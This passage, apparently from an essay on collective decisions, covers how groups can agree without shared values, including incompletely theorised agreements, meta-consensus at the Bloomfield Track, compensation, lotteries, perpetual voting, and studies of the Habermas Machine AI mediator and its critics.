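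This standard protects groups, while a confidence bound is meant to protect individuals. With three agreements among the 388 Swiss travellers, any 130 could claim one. The 38 who cared most about cost would be too few to claim one, though the organisers could still give them one. The 262 who cared most about comfort could claim two if they split into two groups of at least 130 that wanted different things.

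With 45 agreements among 876 people in the energy data, any 20 people would be entitled to one under this standard. Many of the agreements covered only one person each, while one large group shared a single agreement. If 20 members of that group would all have been closer to some other agreement, they would have had a valid complaint. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues don't test for this. Their method sets no limit on the number of agreements, so the 20 could have their own without anyone else giving one up.

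## Acting together without agreeing on values

Separate agreements work only where each group can act on its own. Súdwest-Fryslân could let its districts follow different energy policies, but the same laws apply to all of them, and districts that share a power station have to agree on where to build it and how to fuel it. In such cases, people have to make one decision together even though their values still differ. Sometimes they can find an option that everyone supports for different reasons. If they can't, they need a fair way to share the wins and losses.

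### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1994) describes how people with rival theories of justice can still agree on laws and verdicts. They reach "incompletely theorised agreements", in which they settle on a result, and perhaps a modest reason for it, and leave the deeper theory open. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because the species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. These reasons differ but don't conflict, unlike the reasons people had for wanting Mongin's bridge.

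Sunstein thinks acting together without agreeing on values suits judges, who have many cases to decide, little time, and colleagues they must go on working with. Leaving other people's deepest commitments alone, when the case can be decided without them, is also a way of showing respect. The US Sentencing Commission did something similar when it based its guidelines largely on past practice. Stephen Breyer, one of its members, explained that there were good arguments on opposing sides, and that friends who each ranked crimes by the punishment they deserved would produce different lists.

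People can also agree on a principle and leave particular cases undecided. Legislators who can't agree on how strict a safety rule should be may require only that it be "reasonable" or provide "a margin of safety". Sunstein points out that people who weren't parties to the agreement must then make such words specific. This should worry a minority more than a majority. If four people in a group of ten get the word "fair" into a law and the other six appoint the official who interprets it, the four may have gained very little.

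### A road through the rainforest

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, distinguish between agreement on values, on beliefs about effects, and on what to do. These correspond roughly to weights, scores and rankings of options. Their main example is a three-sided dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia.

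| Camp | What matters most | Belief about the road | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The local community | It benefits the community | Keep it open |
| Preservationists | The environment | It harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, though the community matters too | It benefits the environment | Keep it open |

The Optimists thought tourists who used the road would come to care about the rainforest. They and the Pragmatists had an incompletely theorised agreement: both wanted to keep the road, but for different reasons. The Optimists had values closer to those of the Preservationists, and disagreed with them mainly about the road's effects.

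Dryzek and Niemeyer think full agreement on values, beliefs or preferences is usually out of reach and often undesirable. They instead recommend three forms of what they call meta-consensus. People can recognise one another's values as legitimate without ranking them alike, accept one another's beliefs as credible without sharing them, and agree on what the choice is without agreeing on which option to choose.

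All three forms are relevant to the debate over the Bloomfield Track. Nobody in the study was hostile to the community or the environment, but at first many assumed that helping one must hurt the other. A citizens' jury of twelve then considered five options, from sealing the road with bitumen to closing it. The jurors came to doubt that the road did much for the community. They also took more seriously the claim that any open road would bring further development, although they still disagreed about it. They concluded that the real choice was between closing the road and keeping it open in some form.

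Narrowing the choice in this way makes a vote harder to manipulate. With three or more options, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the outcome. This can't happen with two options. But manipulation can also produce agreement about what the choice is. Before Australia's referendum on becoming a republic, a campaign had portrayed the proposed model as a "politician's republic". Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that this led voters to see the question as being about elites. After taking part in a deliberative poll, people mostly saw it as a choice between a republic and a monarchy.

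Before the jury met, no option was the first choice of more than four of the twelve jurors. Afterwards, seven favoured closing the road. Dryzek and Niemeyer note that this was a move to one extreme rather than a compromise. The other five still wanted something else, no matter how legitimate everyone considered their values.

### Six people against four

Suppose the ten people from earlier sections need one power station. Six of them rate option A at 9 and option B at 1, four rate A at 1 and B at 9, and everyone rates the weaker compromise, C, at 5. Under majority rule, A wins and the four who prefer B get 1 point each. The table compares other ways to share the decision by average points per decision.

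| Method | Each of the six | Each of the four | What the four can count on | When it isn't available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with compensation | 5.8 | 5.8 | At least what they would get without a deal | Payment can't make up for the loss |
| Lottery weighted by group size | 5.8 expected | 4.2 expected | A 40 per cent chance of B | One of the outcomes is intolerable |
| Taking turns over ten decisions | 5.8 | 4.2 | B four times in ten | The decision happens only once |

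The compensation figures are based on the assumption that the recipient gains one point for each point the payer gives up. In total, the six gain more from moving from C to A than the four lose, so there is a surplus to share. If each of the six gives up 3.2 points, each of the four receives 4.8, and each of the ten ends up with 5.8.

This works only if the group does C when talks fail. If the six can impose A, they have no reason to pay anything. The four could offer to pay for C, but they would gain only 16 points from it and the six would lose 24. So compensation mainly protects a minority that already has some power to block a decision. It also fails if the loss is too large to cover, or if the four object on principle.

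Saunders's lottery, which draws one member's vote at random, needs no payments or blocking power and works for a one-off decision. The four would do better under C, because the lottery still leaves them a 60 per cent chance of ending up with 1 point, but the six would prefer the lottery. A lottery also gives each member a one-in-ten chance of imposing a reckless proposal, so the group should first rule out options that nobody should have to live with.

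Taking turns gives each side the same average as the lottery without the risk of a long losing streak. But fixed turns suit only groups with fixed sides. Martin Lackner's *Perpetual Voting* (2020) studies rules that take past losses into account, whoever the losers were. In one simple rule, everyone receives one credit before each vote, and the option whose supporters hold the most credits wins. Its supporters then lose ten credits between them, split equally, and their balances can fall below zero. The next table shows the two sides' total credits just before each vote, if the six always support A and the four always support B.

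| Vote | Credits held by the six | Credits held by the four | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | B |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | B |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | A |

After the fifth vote, both sides are back at zero credits and the pattern repeats, so the four win two votes in every five. When all ten people agree, each spends one credit and receives one, so unanimous decisions don't change anyone's influence on later votes.

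The rule has two weaknesses. It deducts as many credits for a bus timetable as for a power station, so the four could win on timetables and lose on everything important. Members can also save credits by misrepresenting their preferences. If one of the six votes in the first round for an option that has no chance, A still wins by five credits to four, and that member loses no credits and has more influence later. No rule of this kind helps with a power station that will stand for forty years, unless the group can offer the losers a decision of similar importance elsewhere.

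### An AI mediator that revises after objections

These methods take the options as given, but a group can also use its members' objections to draft a better one. Abia and colleagues write that merging value systems by formula is fast and repeatable but may impose a result, while deliberation allows voluntary compromise but is slow and prone to social pressure. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system with features of both, the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. It ran on Chinchilla, a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

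About five people at a time discussed a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took roughly 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. The system drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system combined the predicted rankings, with equal weight for everyone, to select a few.
3. The participants ranked those statements, and the winner went back to the group.
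4. Each person wrote a critique of the winner. The system used the critiques to draft revised statements, which the participants ranked again.
5. The participants chose between the original winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. One experiment compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. In each group, a randomly chosen member acted as mediator, writing a statement for the others and earning a bonus if they preferred it. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and this comparison didn't include the critique stage. Participants preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings didn't differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

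The critiques made more difference. In three further sets of groups, totalling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it. To check, Tessler and colleagues had another 50 groups write critiques and then judge some statements that took the critiques into account and some that ignored them. The groups ranked the statements that took their critiques into account higher.

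To see how the system treated minorities, the researchers used software that scores how far a text agrees or disagrees with a proposal. Where members were split, the minority made up 29 per cent of the group on average. The first statements gave the minority's position a weight of 0.29, equal to its share, and the revised statements gave it 0.36. An objection therefore had an effect in this system that it can't have in the distance formula. But the software measures only which side a statement leans towards, so a statement could score well and still leave out the minority's reasons.

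The participants moved the other way. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups that only read one another's opinions, without a mediator, didn't converge.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change.

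### Later tests and criticism

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, suggest that participants may have trusted the statements because they saw the system as objective, without understanding its designers' choices. If so, some of the endorsement reflects the mediator's reputation and not the content of the agreement.

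Some critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus, so a system that searches for the most widely endorsed statement departs from the theory it is named after. Tessler and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement that remains. That is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it also means that a high endorsement rate doesn't show that the group has reached a decision. The residents of a town can endorse a fair description of their dispute over a power station without agreeing on whether to build it.

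The system's internal vote depends on predictions, which may be less accurate for some people than for others. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay about the Habermas Machine, acknowledges that language models may misread people who write in non-standard English. If the system casts these people's votes wrongly, giving every vote equal weight does little to help them. The participants' own rankings only partly correct this, because they can rank only the statements that reach them.

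The essay credits the simulated election with most of the system's success. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) casts some doubt on how widely that holds. It rebuilt the method on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and scored each statement by how poorly it fitted the person it suited least. The average score was 15.54 with one candidate statement and 15.55 with fifty (lower is better), so adding candidates brought no clear gain. But language models did the judging, and the rebuilt version lacked the original's special training.

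Tessler and colleagues think the approach could extend to hundreds of people, but minorities may be harder to protect in a group that large. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several language models summarise 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes life. Every model was worse at representing people who described their own view as a minority one. Participants didn't critique these summaries, so the result doesn't show that the Habermas Machine would do the same. But it suggests that a critique stage would have more to correct in a large group, where each critique is also one among hundreds.

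### Hidden conflict and changed circumstances

One objection to agreements without shared values is that they only cover up a conflict. Dryzek and Niemeyer also describe a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado that is a hard test for such agreements. Over a series of meetings, a mediator brought together 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists wanted to treat AIDS as a public health issue, and the Christians insisted that it was a moral one.

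Neither side changed its values, but they eventually agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives". They accepted a package that included moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men, though each side still objected to part of it. Afterwards, an argument began over whether being gay was a choice, and the mediator sent everyone home.

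The agreement openly recorded that the parties still held different moral views. A statement claiming that they had found common values would have been false, and either side could have used it against the other later. The Christian participants still thought the law should deny gay people protection, so the activists gained a prevention policy but not recognition as equals.

An agreement reached for different reasons need not be weak. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave five copies of a language model different outlooks, such as protecting free expression or preventing harm, and had them decide whether to remove each of 600 items from a hate-speech dataset. Human annotators disagreed least, at 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, about items on which the copies reached the same decision for different reasons. They disagreed most, at 0.78, when the copies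 reasoned alike but decided differently. An item that offends against every outlook is probably a clear case, so the low disagreement may only reflect how easy clear cases are to agree on. Wawer and Chudziak recommend recording the different explanations with the decision. They also recommend referring cases to people when the copies reason similarly but reach opposite conclusions, because forcing a consensus there may conceal a conflict of values.

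The other objection is that such agreements collapse when circumstances change. John Rawls thought a bargain based on what suits each side would collapse as their relative power shifted, and he wanted agreement on basic institutions to rest on moral reasons. Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that, according to advocates of mediation, agreements made for different reasons do last in practice. Those advocates have an interest in saying so, and whether an agreement lasts probably depends on how many of the parties it needs.

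Suppose the Pragmatists and the Optimists have different reasons to keep the Bloomfield Track open, and each camp has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its reason. If the road needs both camps' support, there is a 19 per cent chance that it will lose that support, compared with 10 per cent if everyone relied on one shared reason. If either camp's support is enough, the chance falls to 1 per cent. Having different reasons therefore makes a decision more likely to last if it needs only a majority, but less likely to last if it must be unanimous.

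Knowing the reasons also helps a group prepare for the change. The Optimists support the road because they expect it to help the rainforest, so they could ask for a review if surveys find new clearing along the route. The Pragmatists would then know in advance what might end the agreement. Changing course is harder with a power station, so a side whose support depends on a prediction may want to agree on the terms and funding for closing it before construction starts.
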